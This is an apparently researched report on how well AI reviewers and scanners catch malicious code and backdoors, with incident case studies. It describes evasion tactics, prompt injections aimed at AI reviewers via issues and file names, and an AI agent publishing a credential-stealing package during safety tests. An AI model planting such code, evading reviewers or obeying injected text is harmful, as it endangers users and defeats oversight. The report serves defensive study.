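The rates in the last column don't give a reliable ranking. GPT-5.5 found 57 percent of the flaws in Airbnb's pull requests, but as part of PRGuard it identified 54 of 63, or 86 percent, in MalPR-Bench. Because the model was the same, the difference probably comes from the flaws, the tool around the model or the rule for counting a flaw as found. The published rates aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

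What counts as a catch can greatly change the result. On the same 31 reviews, CodeRabbit's rate is 77 percent if a rejection is enough and 52 percent if the reviewer must identify the flaw. Instructions matter too, because checking style, speed and ordinary bugs can distract a reviewer from security flaws. The most useful test for a team is the one closest to its own language and set-up, though even that rate is approximate.

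### Accidental flaws as a guide to backdoors

SecPRBench is the best available guide for backdoors that look exactly like honest mistakes. Its results suggest that the strongest models would explain about three in four such backdoors in systems code. For web applications, where memory-safety flaws are rarer, the 62 to 70 percent recall on logic errors is probably a better estimate.

An attacker with access to the same reviewer may test a backdoor against it in advance, as with SAST tools, so these detection rates are better treated as upper limits. This is a little harder with an AI reviewer because its verdicts vary between runs, and a backdoor that passes the attacker's test may still be caught in the real review. Private instructions and code also make the real review harder to copy.

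Repeated attempts favour the attacker. If each backdoor independently has a one-in-four chance of getting past the reviewer, the probability that at least one of four gets through is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 percent. A team that recognised the first backdoor as sabotage would presumably check the author's other changes, but it would have no reason to if it took the backdoor for an honest mistake.

None of these results shows that AI reviewers recognise malicious intent. SecPRBench gives credit for explaining a flaw, whatever its origin. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* assumes that a reviewer cannot infer the author's intent and should therefore distrust everything in the pull request, including comments and tests. That seems the right approach to subtle backdoors, because a team can keep a dangerous change out without proving malicious intent, provided that somebody corrects the actual flaw.

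The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the claim, that AI reviewers can find many flaws that require understanding the surrounding code, including some that rule-based tools miss. CodeQL's queries applied to 21 of the 31 MalPR-Bench cases in the table and identified none of the target flaws.

### The missing false-alarm rates

A recall of 78 percent is useful only if developers can keep up with the alarms. SecPRBench's results on repaired code don't show how often models wrongly report a flaw that has been removed. The judge never ruled that a removed flaw was still present, but it credits a finding only when the finding describes the flaw and the code contains it. Correctly repaired code no longer contains the flaw, so the judge would credit no findings however many times a model wrongly reported it.

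The four leading models reported at least one problem in 83 to 97 percent of the repaired changes, averaging 2.2 to 3.4 findings per review. Some of these findings may be real, because the repair removes only one known flaw. Most of the models were also prompted to report anything plausible. Still, a team that used this set-up to reject every change with a finding would reject the large majority of changes.

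MalPR-Bench counts wrongful rejections, but on a small sample. PRGuard rejected five of the 50 benign changes when running on GPT-5.5 and four when running on DeepSeek. The DeepSeek rate is 8 percent, but with so few changes the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent. CodeRabbit reviewed six benign changes and rejected none, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 39 percent.

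On the 63 malicious cases outside the set it had discovered, PRGuard on DeepSeek rejected 49, or 78 percent. If one pull request in 1,000 were malicious, its precision would be

(0.78 × 0.001) / (0.78 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.999) ≈ 1 percent.

About 99 in 100 rejections would be wrong. A company with 10,000 pull requests a week would see about 800 wrongful rejections, compared with three at the rate Datadog reports for BewAIre. But the benign changes in MalPR-Bench are all security fixes, which may look more suspicious than ordinary changes, so the false-positive rate could be much lower in daily use.

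To settle the question, researchers would have to measure recall and false alarms with the same model, prompt and settings, and use ordinary pull requests to measure the false alarms. If an AI reviewer raised no false alarms on 3,000 harmless changes, researchers could be fairly confident that its true false-alarm rate was below 0.1 percent. But Grok 4.6 averages about three findings per review, so at that rate experts would first have to check about 9,000 findings to decide which were real.

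## Whether AI authorship itself makes malicious code harder to detect

Developers introduced the vulnerabilities in SecPRBench, so its detection rates apply to an AI agent's code only if authorship doesn't affect detection. People who think it does give three reasons, any of which could be true without the others: scanners can't identify who wrote a change, AI-written malicious code looks different, and the volume of AI-written code weakens review.

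### What a repository records about authors

Git, the standard system for storing a project's history, records an author name and email address with every commit. These come from settings on the author's machine, and a site such as GitHub matches them to an account. AI agents can leave further traces. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace and checked samples by hand. The last column gives the share of matches that were correct in their April 2026 data.

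| Trace | Example | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Devin's bot account | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | A line naming Claude as co-author | 90.5% |
| A tag on the developer's name | "(aider)" | 86.8% |
| A settings file for the agent | `CLAUDE.md` | 92.0% |

The first three traces are good evidence that an agent took part in a particular commit, but a settings file shows only that somebody set the project up for an agent.

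The absence of an AI agent's trace is much weaker evidence that a person wrote the code. In data up to late 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but only 28,154 (3.3 percent) came from Claude's own account. A separate dataset lists 814,522 pull requests opened by OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. They attribute the gap to squash merging, which combines a pull request's commits into one and can erase the agent's name.

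Users can also remove the traces of AI authorship. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text and that Cursor lets them switch it off. Because a co-author line is ordinary text, an attacker could also add one to a handwritten backdoor and lead investigators to examine an agent that wasn't involved.

A project's records sometimes can't settle how much of a change AI wrote. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said that AI had only completed lines, and the commits carried no agent's name.

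AI authorship doesn't affect detection by most scanners. Sajadi and colleagues point out that CodeQL can follow untrusted input to a dangerous command whether a developer or a language model wrote the code in between. Datadog's BewAIre is an exception, because its model also receives information about the author.

### Guessing authorship from the change

If a scanner could recognise AI-written code from its content, a team could apply stricter checks to it even without a record that an AI wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories. They removed the agents' names and trained detectors to separate commits by five agents from commits with no sign of an agent.

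Given one random commit by an agent and one by a human, the best detectors ranked the agent's commit as more likely to be AI work about 86 percent of the time. But agents made only 5.9 percent of the commits in the test. The most precise detector found half of the agents' commits, and only 33 percent of the commits it flagged were known to be theirs. The true precision may be higher, because some of the commits counted as human probably came from agents whose users had removed the attribution.

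Most of the evidence that distinguished AI commits from human ones was in the commit message. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human commits. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, a detector that used only the changed code did little better than chance. It ranked Claude Code's commit above the human one 53 percent of the time, and Copilot's 55 percent. A developer can remove much of the remaining evidence by asking the agent for a short message.

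The detectors also depended on training data from the agent they were meant to detect. One trained only on other agents identified 0.5 percent of Claude Code's commits at its chosen threshold. A detector could therefore miss almost all commits from a new model, or from an old one with a new message style.

Scanners mostly can't tell who wrote a change, so a team that wants to treat AI-written code differently has to record authorship when it commits the code. These results also suggest that agents' ordinary code is hard to tell from people's, so an agent's backdoor may not look very different from a person's either. This is only indirect evidence, because the study included no known backdoors.

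### Detectors that learn a contributor's habits

Authorship records matter much more to tools that look for unusual behaviour. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that learns a project's history from commit logs and repository data, without reading the code, and flags a commit only if several factors look suspicious together. The table lists its five factors and the probable effect on each of one agent account that writes for a whole team. The last column is an inference from the tool's design, because the paper was published before such accounts were common.

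| Factor | What the tool checks | Probable effect of a shared agent account |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Seven measures, such as lines added, against the averages for the project and the contributor | The contributor's average mixes many people's work |
| Sensitive files | Changes to build and configuration files | None |
| File history | Whether the author has changed the file before, and how often | The account has soon changed most files |
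| Trust | Account age, past commits, rejected pull requests and other signs | Everyone shares the account's good record |
| Pull requests | Links to a rejected pull request | None |

By default, the tool treats a measure as an outlier if it is more than two standard deviations from the mean. Suppose Ana usually adds about 20 lines per commit, with a standard deviation of 10, so anything over 40 lines is unusual for her. Her colleague Ben averages 400 lines, with a standard deviation of 150. If they commit equally often through one agent account, its commits have a mean of 210 lines and a standard deviation of about 218, so the limit rises to roughly 645. An attacker who hijacks Ana's session and adds 300 lines in one commit would exceed her limit but not the shared account's.

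Shared accounts are already common. Copilot's coding agent commits under one account, which Khosravani and Mockus found in 85,739 projects. Anomalicious learns from each project separately, so the problem arises whenever several people in the same project use the agent.

Claude Code usually commits under the developer's own name, and in Horikawa and colleagues' data its median commit changed 60 lines, compared with 21 for human commits. When a developer starts using the agent, their behaviour may therefore look abnormal, and the tool would raise false alarms until the average caught up. After that, large changes would no longer stand out.

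Even with human baselines, Anomalicious detected only 53 percent of the malicious commits in 15 infected repositories, although it flagged less than 1 percent of all commits in most of them. Losing those baselines weakens it further. Participants in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* also warned that a contributor without a reputation isn't necessarily malicious, since new developers join projects all the time. It is just as easy to wrongly trust an agent's account, because a long record of good commits is no evidence about the person now giving the agent instructions. If projects recorded who requested each change, a detector could compare the change with that person's earlier requests.

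### Accidental flaws in AI-written and human-written patches

The claim that AI-written malicious code looks different is harder to test, because most studies of AI-written code examine accidental flaws. Sajadi and colleagues compared patches that developers and AI systems wrote for the same SWE-bench problems. They ran CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit on the files before and after each patch and kept only new findings. They treated a file as suspect if at least two tools reported something new in it, and one researcher then checked each finding by hand.

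Across more than 20,000 problems, Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, while developers introduced 12. They tested the other AI systems only on a subset of 2,294 problems:

| Source of the patches | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Problems affected |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 9 | 8 |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 2 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 3 |
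| SWE-agent | 4 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 44 | 11 |

The counts for agents other than OpenHands are too small to show much. Three problems account for 35 of OpenHands's 44 vulnerabilities, and in one of them the agent produced a diff of more than 500,000 lines. The agents whose models are named ran on versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025, so current agents may do better.

In the larger comparison, the scanners raised a similar number of alarms for Llama (1,440) and for developers (1,398), so an alarm on Llama's code was about 11 times as likely to be a confirmed vulnerability as one on developers' code. (The three tools' separate counts add up to 1,768 and 1,105 instead, which would make it about seven times as likely.) Llama often made mistakes that static analysis has rules for, such as running user input as code. In this respect, AI authorship made the scanners' alarms more reliable.

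However, the study can't show whether AI-written flaws are easier to detect, because it counted only flaws that the scanners flagged. The filter also removed some real flaws. Sajadi and colleagues checked 60 discarded alarms and found that six pointed to insecure code, four of them in developers' patches.

*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined refactoring changes by AI agents. Of 2,528 Python files, 119 (4.7 percent) gained Bandit warnings, mostly about risky habits rather than serious vulnerabilities. The study had no matching group of human refactorings, so the figure doesn't show whether agents do worse than people.

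None of these models was instructed to cause harm. Their mistakes could still help an attacker, because a planted flaw attracts less suspicion in a project where agents often make the same mistake.

### What generative AI changes in malicious packages

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* explains that defenders used to catch many malicious packages because they had broken language, thin documentation, obvious copying, or a function that the attacker had reused from earlier malware. Amazon published the article on 29 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Amazon Links North Korea to Open Source Software Attacks*, and corrected a detail in August.

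Generative AI removes many of those clues. According to AWS, an attacker can use it to surround a backdoor with thousands of lines of tidy, well-commented code and to invent a maintainer and a plausible commit history. The attacker can also rewrite each copy so that no fixed pattern matches them all.

This is plausible, but AWS gives no detection rates and doesn't compare AI-written packages with handwritten ones. Amazon also sells a scanner, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. AWS doesn't claim that AI wrote the malware in the attacks it attributes to the North Korean group. In three of the four attacks, the group deceived a trusted maintainer of a popular package and then published a malicious update.

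The effect should depend on what a scanner looks for:

- A scanner that matches known code or text will miss rewritten copies. Attackers on npm have often reused code under new names, so this could be a considerable loss.
- Learned detectors that rely on superficial properties, such as counts of file types, may also do worse, and they already miss more malware as it changes over time.
- Rules about behaviour should suffer less. A package that steals an access key still has to read the key and send it somewhere, however good its documentation is.
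- An AI reviewer can follow the behaviour too, but a convincing explanation in the comments may persuade it that the behaviour is legitimate. AWS also expects more attackers to hide instructions to AI reviewers in comments and test files.

AWS reports several other changes that don't require AI. Attackers split one attack across several packages that each look harmless, keep the decryption key on their own server, or make the malware check that it is on a real developer's machine before it does anything. These methods defeat behavioural scanners more directly than fluent comments do. If detection rates fall over the next few years, it will be hard to know how much generative AI contributed.

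### More code and less discussion

In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues followed, Claude Code's share of the tested commits rose from 0.3 percent to 10.8 percent in just over a year. These figures count only commits with a recognised trace, so part of the rise could be due to users leaving attribution on more often.

More code changes don't affect a scanner's recall, but they can make its alarms less useful. The scanner in the first section caught 9 of 10 malicious changes and raised about 100 false alarms on 10,000 changes. If agents add another 10,000 harmless changes, it still catches nine but raises about 200 false alarms, so its precision falls from about 8 to 4 percent.

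Some evidence suggests that people discuss agents' changes very little. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) examined 7,191 pull requests by agents to popular Python projects and found that 69.8 percent had no comments. Of the 4,762 uncommented pull requests that maintainers had merged or closed, Codex had written 4,557, and maintainers merged 95.7 percent of those.

Someone who merged a change without comment may still have read it carefully, or may have asked Codex for it and watched it work. The result also mostly concerns one product. Most importantly, Hasan and colleagues didn't count how many pull requests by people in the same projects had no comments, and maintainers may merge many small human changes without comment too.

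Security warnings seemed to make little difference to what maintainers merged. Hasan and colleagues found similar Semgrep results for accepted and rejected changes, but 98.5 percent of the changes didn't alter the number of warnings, so maintainers rarely had a new or resolved warning to react to. More worryingly, Almukhtar and colleagues found that developers merged 322 of 438 refactoring pull requests (73.5 percent), including 27 that added Bandit warnings. It isn't clear whether those developers had seen the warnings or had judged them harmless.

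Other evidence suggests that developers still review AI-written code. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1 percent of merged Claude Code pull requests had undergone further changes, such as bug fixes. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers later reverted 1.1 percent of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6 percent of human commits in the same projects. For OpenHands, developers reverted 1.38 percent of the agent's commits and 1.03 percent of human ones. Revert rates are a poor guide to backdoors, though, because a good backdoor causes none of the visible problems that lead developers to undo changes.

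The claim that volume weakens review is therefore plausible but unproven. A better test would measure how long reviewers spend on each change and how many known flaws they catch as their workload grows, for both human-written and AI-written code.

### A fair comparison

To find out whether authorship itself affects detection, researchers would need to run the same scanner on matched malicious changes by people and by AI agents. Sajadi and colleagues matched the tasks, but they studied accidental flaws and used the scanners to find them. A suitable experiment could work as follows:

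1. Researchers choose a real project, an ordinary request and a specific flaw, such as a missing ownership check. They write an exploit that succeeds only if the flaw is present, so they don't depend on a scanner to confirm it.
2. A developer and an agent each carry out the request twice, once with the flaw and once without. This produces harmful and harmless code from both sources.
3. The researchers keep only pairs of similar length that change a similar number of files. They remove names and co-author lines and rewrite every commit message in one standard form, since long messages give agents away.
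4. They run the same version of the scanner with the same settings on all four changes. An AI reviewer needs several runs, because its verdict can vary.
5. People who don't know the source of each change decide whether the scanner found the planted flaw.

The harmless changes are essential because an AI reviewer may flag more of the agents' code whether or not it is malicious. Suppose it flags 80 percent of the agents' backdoors and 70 percent of the developers', but also 20 percent of the agents' harmless changes and only 10 percent of the developers'. The reviewer may then be reacting to the way agents write rather than detecting their backdoors better.

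The experiment doesn't need to be very large. Suppose the scanner catches 75 percent of the human-written backdoors and 65 percent of the AI-written ones, with only the human version caught in 20 percent of pairs and only the AI version in 10 percent. About 230 pairs would then give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. SecPRBench already has 265 changes, though producing four versions of each would take much more work.

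The researchers should also vary which model writes the code and which one reviews it, so that they don't mistake blind spots shared within a family of models for an effect of AI authorship.

Datadog could start with the simulated attacks it already has for testing BewAIre, some written by its staff and some by language models. The attacks in the two groups probably don't match in size or type, but separate detection rates would at least show whether there is a large difference to explain.

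## How real malicious changes were found

Researchers running a benchmark already know which changes are malicious, but in a real attack someone has to discover them, often without a scanner's help. Accounts of real incidents can show who noticed the changes, how long it took, and whether one of the usual tools could have found them sooner.

### A slow login exposed the xz backdoor

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In early 2024 it became the standard example of a subtle backdoor, one written by a person rather than an AI agent. The backdoor interfered with SSH, the usual way of logging in to a remote server.

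An engineer, rather than a scanner, found the xz backdoor. Andres Freund noticed that SSH logins on his Debian Linux systems were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting problems in xz's library. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reports that a failed login took 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it. He first suspected Debian's copy of the package, then found that the original project's releases contained the same code.

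Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two affected releases to late February and 9 March. Freund published his findings on 29 March, about a month after the backdoor was first released. That was early enough to prevent most of the harm, because few Linux distributions had adopted the new releases, and most of those only in pre-release versions.

Freund writes that he is not a security researcher. His discovery depended on the delay the backdoor caused by searching slowly through the program's memory at startup. If the attacker had made that search faster, Freund would have had only the Valgrind errors to go on, and the second release already contained changes meant to remove them.

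The usual scanners were unlikely to detect the backdoor. An SCA tool needs a published vulnerability record, and Red Hat assigned one only after Freund's report. SAST on the public repository would have missed the script that activated the backdoor, because that script was only in the release archives. Most of the remaining code was in the repository, but the attacker had disguised it as compressed test files, which rules for source code don't cover.

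Comparing the release archives with the repository would have revealed the extra script, if someone had picked it out from the harmless differences. An AI reviewer might also have flagged a commit that added test files no test used. It is reasonable to expect this of a good reviewer, but nobody can say whether an AI reviewer would have done it in 2024. Running the software in a sandbox could easily have shown nothing, because the backdoor stayed inactive in some debugging environments.

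### PromptMink and a package already known to be malicious

No scanner detected the xz attack. In PromptMink, a malware campaign on npm, a scanner flagged the malicious package months before an AI agent helped add it to a project.

ReversingLabs, a firm that sells package scanning, named the campaign and attributes it to a North Korean group. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, explains that the attackers published packages in two layers. A bait package offers useful cryptocurrency functions and has no malicious code of its own, but one of its many dependencies is a payload package that steals passwords and wallet keys. The main events were:

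- **25 September 2025.** ReversingLabs began to detect an early payload package, @hash-validator/v2.
- **7 October 2025.** npm removed that package. The attackers published the same code the same day as @validate-sdk/v2, which ReversingLabs also detected that month.
- **28 February 2026.** A commit to openpaw-graveyard, a program that trades cryptocurrency by itself, added the bait package @solana-launchpad/sdk. The commit listed Claude Opus as a co-author.
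- **24 March 2026.** The attackers published another version of @validate-sdk/v2 on npm.
- **29 April 2026.** ReversingLabs published its report.

The report's title is a little misleading, since the commit added the clean bait package, which then brought in the malicious one. The co-author line shows only that Claude took part in the commit, so either the developer or Claude may have chosen the package.

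ReversingLabs had detected the payload more than four months before the commit, which is good evidence that malicious-package scanners work whether a person or an AI agent chooses the package. But the detection didn't protect the project, because nothing checked the agent's choice against the firm's results, and npm was still accepting new versions of the payload in late March.

An SCA tool could have made that connection if its database included the payload and it checked indirect dependencies. The project's own requirements list would have included only the bait. A waiting period would not have helped, because the older versions of the payload were malicious too.

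ReversingLabs found the affected project by looking for anyone who used the packages, and noticed the commit sometime in the two months before its report. The firm's public database also warns about the bait package. In Pezo's demonstration, Google's Gemini CLI looks up the bait there and advises the user not to install it. This shows that an agent can use such a warning if it is connected to the database, but the analysts who wrote the entry had already done most of the work of identifying the package as malicious.

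The two layers made each detection less useful. When npm removed a payload, the attackers published the same code under another name and pointed the bait to it, so the bait kept its reputation. They did this again on 20 November, the day another security firm, JFrog, published an article about part of the campaign. A scanner that checks only the present contents of each package has to analyse each republished payload as if it were new. One that also recorded which packages had depended on known malware could have flagged the bait as suspicious.

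The attackers also changed the payload as scanners caught it. In February 2026 its size jumped from 5.1 kilobytes to about 85 megabytes because they had hidden the code inside an executable file. In March they switched to smaller compiled files. A scanner that reads only JavaScript would have found little in either version. Guo and colleagues found no evasion in most npm malware and suggested that attackers didn't need it. PromptMink suggests that attackers will make the effort to evade detection once somebody removes their packages.

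AI may have helped the attackers write the code, but it also left clues. One package's README still contained a model's question about whether it should "also obfuscate the README a bit". Attackers can evidently be careless with AI too, though AWS may be right to expect that generative AI will generally remove the careless mistakes that used to give malware away.

Pezo argues that the campaign deceived AI agents more successfully than people, but the evidence is weak. ReversingLabs counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months but describes only two users, the trading program and a bot that had mentioned the bait package on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Both left public traces. A developer who installed the package on a private machine would have left none, so the firm was more likely to find agents than people.

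### The hackerbot-claw pull requests

Datadog's AI reviewer had a much faster success against hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that claimed to be an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026 it opened 16 pull requests, two issues (reports or requests to a project's developers) and eight comments across nine repositories. The timeline that Hamsen and colleagues give for one Datadog repository shows how little time a reviewer may have:

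| Time on 27 February (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:26:25 | The account opens a pull request |
| 5:26:42 | Datadog's build system runs the attacker's command, which fails |
| 5:26:58 | Datadog receives BewAIre's alert |
| 5:44:30 | The account opens a second pull request |
| 5:44:45 | The build system runs the new command, which works |
| 5:46:45 | The attacker pushes a harmless commit to a new branch |
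| 16:28:00 | Datadog merges a fix |

BewAIre flagged both pull requests, but the attack succeeded on the second attempt, nearly 18 minutes after the first alert. The first alert notified Datadog's security staff but didn't stop the build system from accepting another pull request from the same account.

If the build had waited for BewAIre's verdict, neither command would have run. Waiting would add only half a minute to a build, but each false alarm would hold up a legitimate change until somebody cleared it. These delays seem acceptable for pull requests from strangers, which are a small part of Datadog's total.

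Datadog avoided serious damage because of the limits it had placed on its build system. The attacker could add a branch but could not change the main branch, alter release tags, approve a pull request or access critical secrets. These limits work whether or not a scanner detects the attack.

The malicious text was in a file's name, not in its contents. Datadog's workflow pasted the names of changed files into a command, much as the web application in the section on rule-based analysis pasted a visitor's name into a database query. So static analysis could have helped before the attack by finding the flaw in the workflow. Hamsen and colleagues include a command for zizmor, a scanner for such workflow files, in their advice to other projects, but they don't report whether it would have flagged this one.

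About two hours later, the same account opened two issues in Datadog's main repository containing instructions aimed at a Claude-based workflow that assigns new issues to teams. Claude identified both as manipulation attempts and did not follow them. None of the scanner categories covers attacks through issues well, because an issue contains no code change.

A team that uses a cheaper model for such tasks might be at greater risk. Hamsen and colleagues cite a 58.4 percent chance that an attacker with 10 attempts gets Claude Haiku 4.5 to follow a planted instruction. They advise teams to give these workflows very few permissions, as Datadog did here.

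The hackerbot-claw attack was a fairly easy test of AI review. The pull requests contained an encoded command that downloaded and ran a program, and the attacker named its branch with a pair of emojis. An AI reviewer that catches this in seconds may still miss a subtler change, such as a deleted ownership check.

### The altered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026 an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that the malicious extension was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. It collected information about each machine and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access.

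Phorion claims the discovery. It sells endpoint monitoring software for Macs, which watches what programs do on a computer instead of checking their code in advance. Phorion's chief executive published his analysis the next day (Hall, 2026, *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*). A Russian news report, *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026), adds that Phorion first noticed suspicious activity on users' computers. Cursor writes that it removed the extension immediately upon detection but doesn't say who detected it.

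This code fit the categories that a malicious-package scanner uses. Hall found it at the start of the extension's main file, before what looked like the normal extension. It gathered data, sent it to an outside server and set itself to run again when the machine restarted. Guo and colleagues found all three behaviours in npm malware. Comparing the file with Anthropic's own copy would probably also have exposed the added code.

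The difficulty was scanning the right place. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's explanation that the attacker put the malicious copies "directly on the cache" behind Cursor's own marketplace. A scan of Open VSX, a public marketplace that supplies several editors, would therefore have found only clean files, and a check on newly uploaded extensions might never have run. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) had placed the malicious copy on Open VSX, but later accounts contradict this.

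A different kind of monitoring had already caught part of the attack. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the attacker began with a stolen key to Fireworks AI, which Cursor used to train and run models. The key gave access to old records of AI coding sessions, some of which contained passwords for other services. Cursor detected the intrusion through its monitoring and replaced the exposed credentials it knew about, but the attacker already had another that let them publish extensions.

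Bugs in the malicious code limited the damage. It needed administrator rights to switch on SSH, and on most machines it didn't have them. Cursor concludes that remote access would have failed except in highly unusual circumstances. Hall is more cautious, because some Mac users already have remote login switched on, and the attacker's key would have worked on their machines. Help Net Security reports that the extension also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access keys. The attacker could use that list to choose which machines to target first.

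A one-day waiting period for new extension versions would have covered the whole 11 hours. But if Phorion noticed the attack from activity on users' machines, someone had to install the extension first. In that case, if everyone had waited a day, the first victims would have come a day later.

Thoughtworks cites research by the firm Wiz on a group of attackers that compromised the security scanner Trivy and a tool that connects programs to language models. A scanner usually has access to source code and passwords, so a team that adds one to every build has to trust another program. Thoughtworks recommends watching developers' machines for new SSH keys, new startup programs and editors that open connections to unfamiliar servers. Those checks would have matched what the Claude Code extension did, whichever marketplace it came from.

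### When the agent published the malware

Unlike the other cases, the PyPI package that Claude Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's safety tests involved no outside attacker. According to Trent's account, PyPI removed the package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems.

A malicious-package scanner could still have flagged the code for stealing credentials. An SCA lookup would almost certainly have been too late for the 15 systems, because a public record was unlikely to appear within the hour.

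The absence of an attacker matters more for tools that judge intent. Instructions, commit messages and an author's history are poor evidence when the agent believes it is carrying out a legitimate exercise. An investigator who found the package without knowing about the tests would probably have blamed a criminal.

### Who noticed first, and how soon

Each delay in the table starts when the malicious code first appeared in public, except PromptMink's, which starts at the commit.

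| Incident | Route | What changed | First known detector | Delay | Scanner category that could have applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz Utils | A trusted project's releases | A compression library gained a backdoor | An engineer investigating slow logins | About a month | None reliably; a comparison of release and repository might have helped |
| PromptMink | A dependency in a commit co-credited to Claude Opus | A trading program gained an indirect malicious dependency | ReversingLabs, for both the package and the affected project | Package detected over four months before the commit; project found within two months after it | Malicious-package scanner, or SCA with a record of the payload |
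| hackerbot-claw | Pull requests from an outside account | A file name carried a command | Datadog's AI reviewer | 33 seconds for the first pull request | AI reviewer; SAST for the flaw in the workflow |
| Claude Code extension | An editor's marketplace | The assistant's extension gained a backdoor | Phorion's endpoint monitoring, by its own account | Up to 11 hours | Malicious-package scanner, if it had covered the marketplace |
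| Mythos 5 package | A package that an agent published on PyPI | A new package stole credentials | PyPI removed it | About an hour | Malicious-package scanner |

These delays are not a fair comparison of how fast each kind of detector works. BewAIre checked each pull request as it opened, so it was unlikely to take a month. Freund was not looking for malware. The attacks also differed greatly in how hard they were to detect, and the crudest one was found fastest.

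Fast detection was not always enough, either. ReversingLabs detected PromptMink early, but the malicious dependency still entered a project, and the attacker's command still ran even though Datadog detected hackerbot-claw within seconds. In both cases, the people who received the correct result could not act on it in time.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

These incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often scanners work, because they include only attacks that were noticed. Suppose that in a year attackers release 100 crude packages and 100 subtle backdoors, and that scanners catch 90 of the packages while people find 5 of the backdoors. Scanners would have caught 90 of the 95 known attacks, or about 95 percent, but only 45 percent of all 200. Subtle backdoors would also look rare, at 5 of the 95 known attacks, although they were half of the total.

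Known cases also understate the average time to discovery, because backdoors that are still hidden have no recorded delay. The bias is worst for recent attacks. For example, a backdoor added in October 2026 that takes a year to find would be missing from data collected through the end of 2026.

Selective publication adds another bias. ReversingLabs, Datadog and Phorion all sell security products, and each wrote the main account of its own success. A company has much less reason to publish an attack that its product missed, and may not know about it. The incidents are still well supported. Cursor confirmed the malicious extension, JFrog had reported on part of PromptMink, and the security firm StepSecurity identified hackerbot-claw separately. Hamsen and colleagues admit that the attacker got through on the second attempt, which makes the rest of their account more believable.

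Statisticians have a method for estimating what nobody has counted, which they often use for wild animals. If two independent detectors find a and b attacks, with m found by both, the total is roughly

a × b / m.

If a scanner found 60 malicious packages and a separate team of researchers found 40, with 30 in common, the estimated total would be 60 × 40 / 30 = 80. Together they would have found 70, so both would have missed about 10. This method assumes that one detector's misses are unrelated to the other's. But attacks that are hard for one to detect are usually hard for the other, so the true number missed would probably be higher. Public malware databases are especially unsuitable for this method because they contain records copied from one another.

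None of the AI-related cases in the table is a subtle backdoor in first-party code. Attackers may not have tried many, since cruder methods still work well, or they may have succeeded unnoticed. These incidents don't show which explanation is right, but xz is some reason to worry about the second, because Freund needed a lucky clue even though the backdoor slowed down every affected login.

A team can learn more by running its own test. A few trusted people could submit, say, 20 harmless imitations of subtle backdoors through the team's normal review over several months, with a safeguard that stops any of them from reaching users. Because the team would know how many were submitted, it could count the misses too. If reviewers and scanners caught 15, the estimated detection rate would be 75 percent, with a wide plausible range of about 51 to 91 percent.
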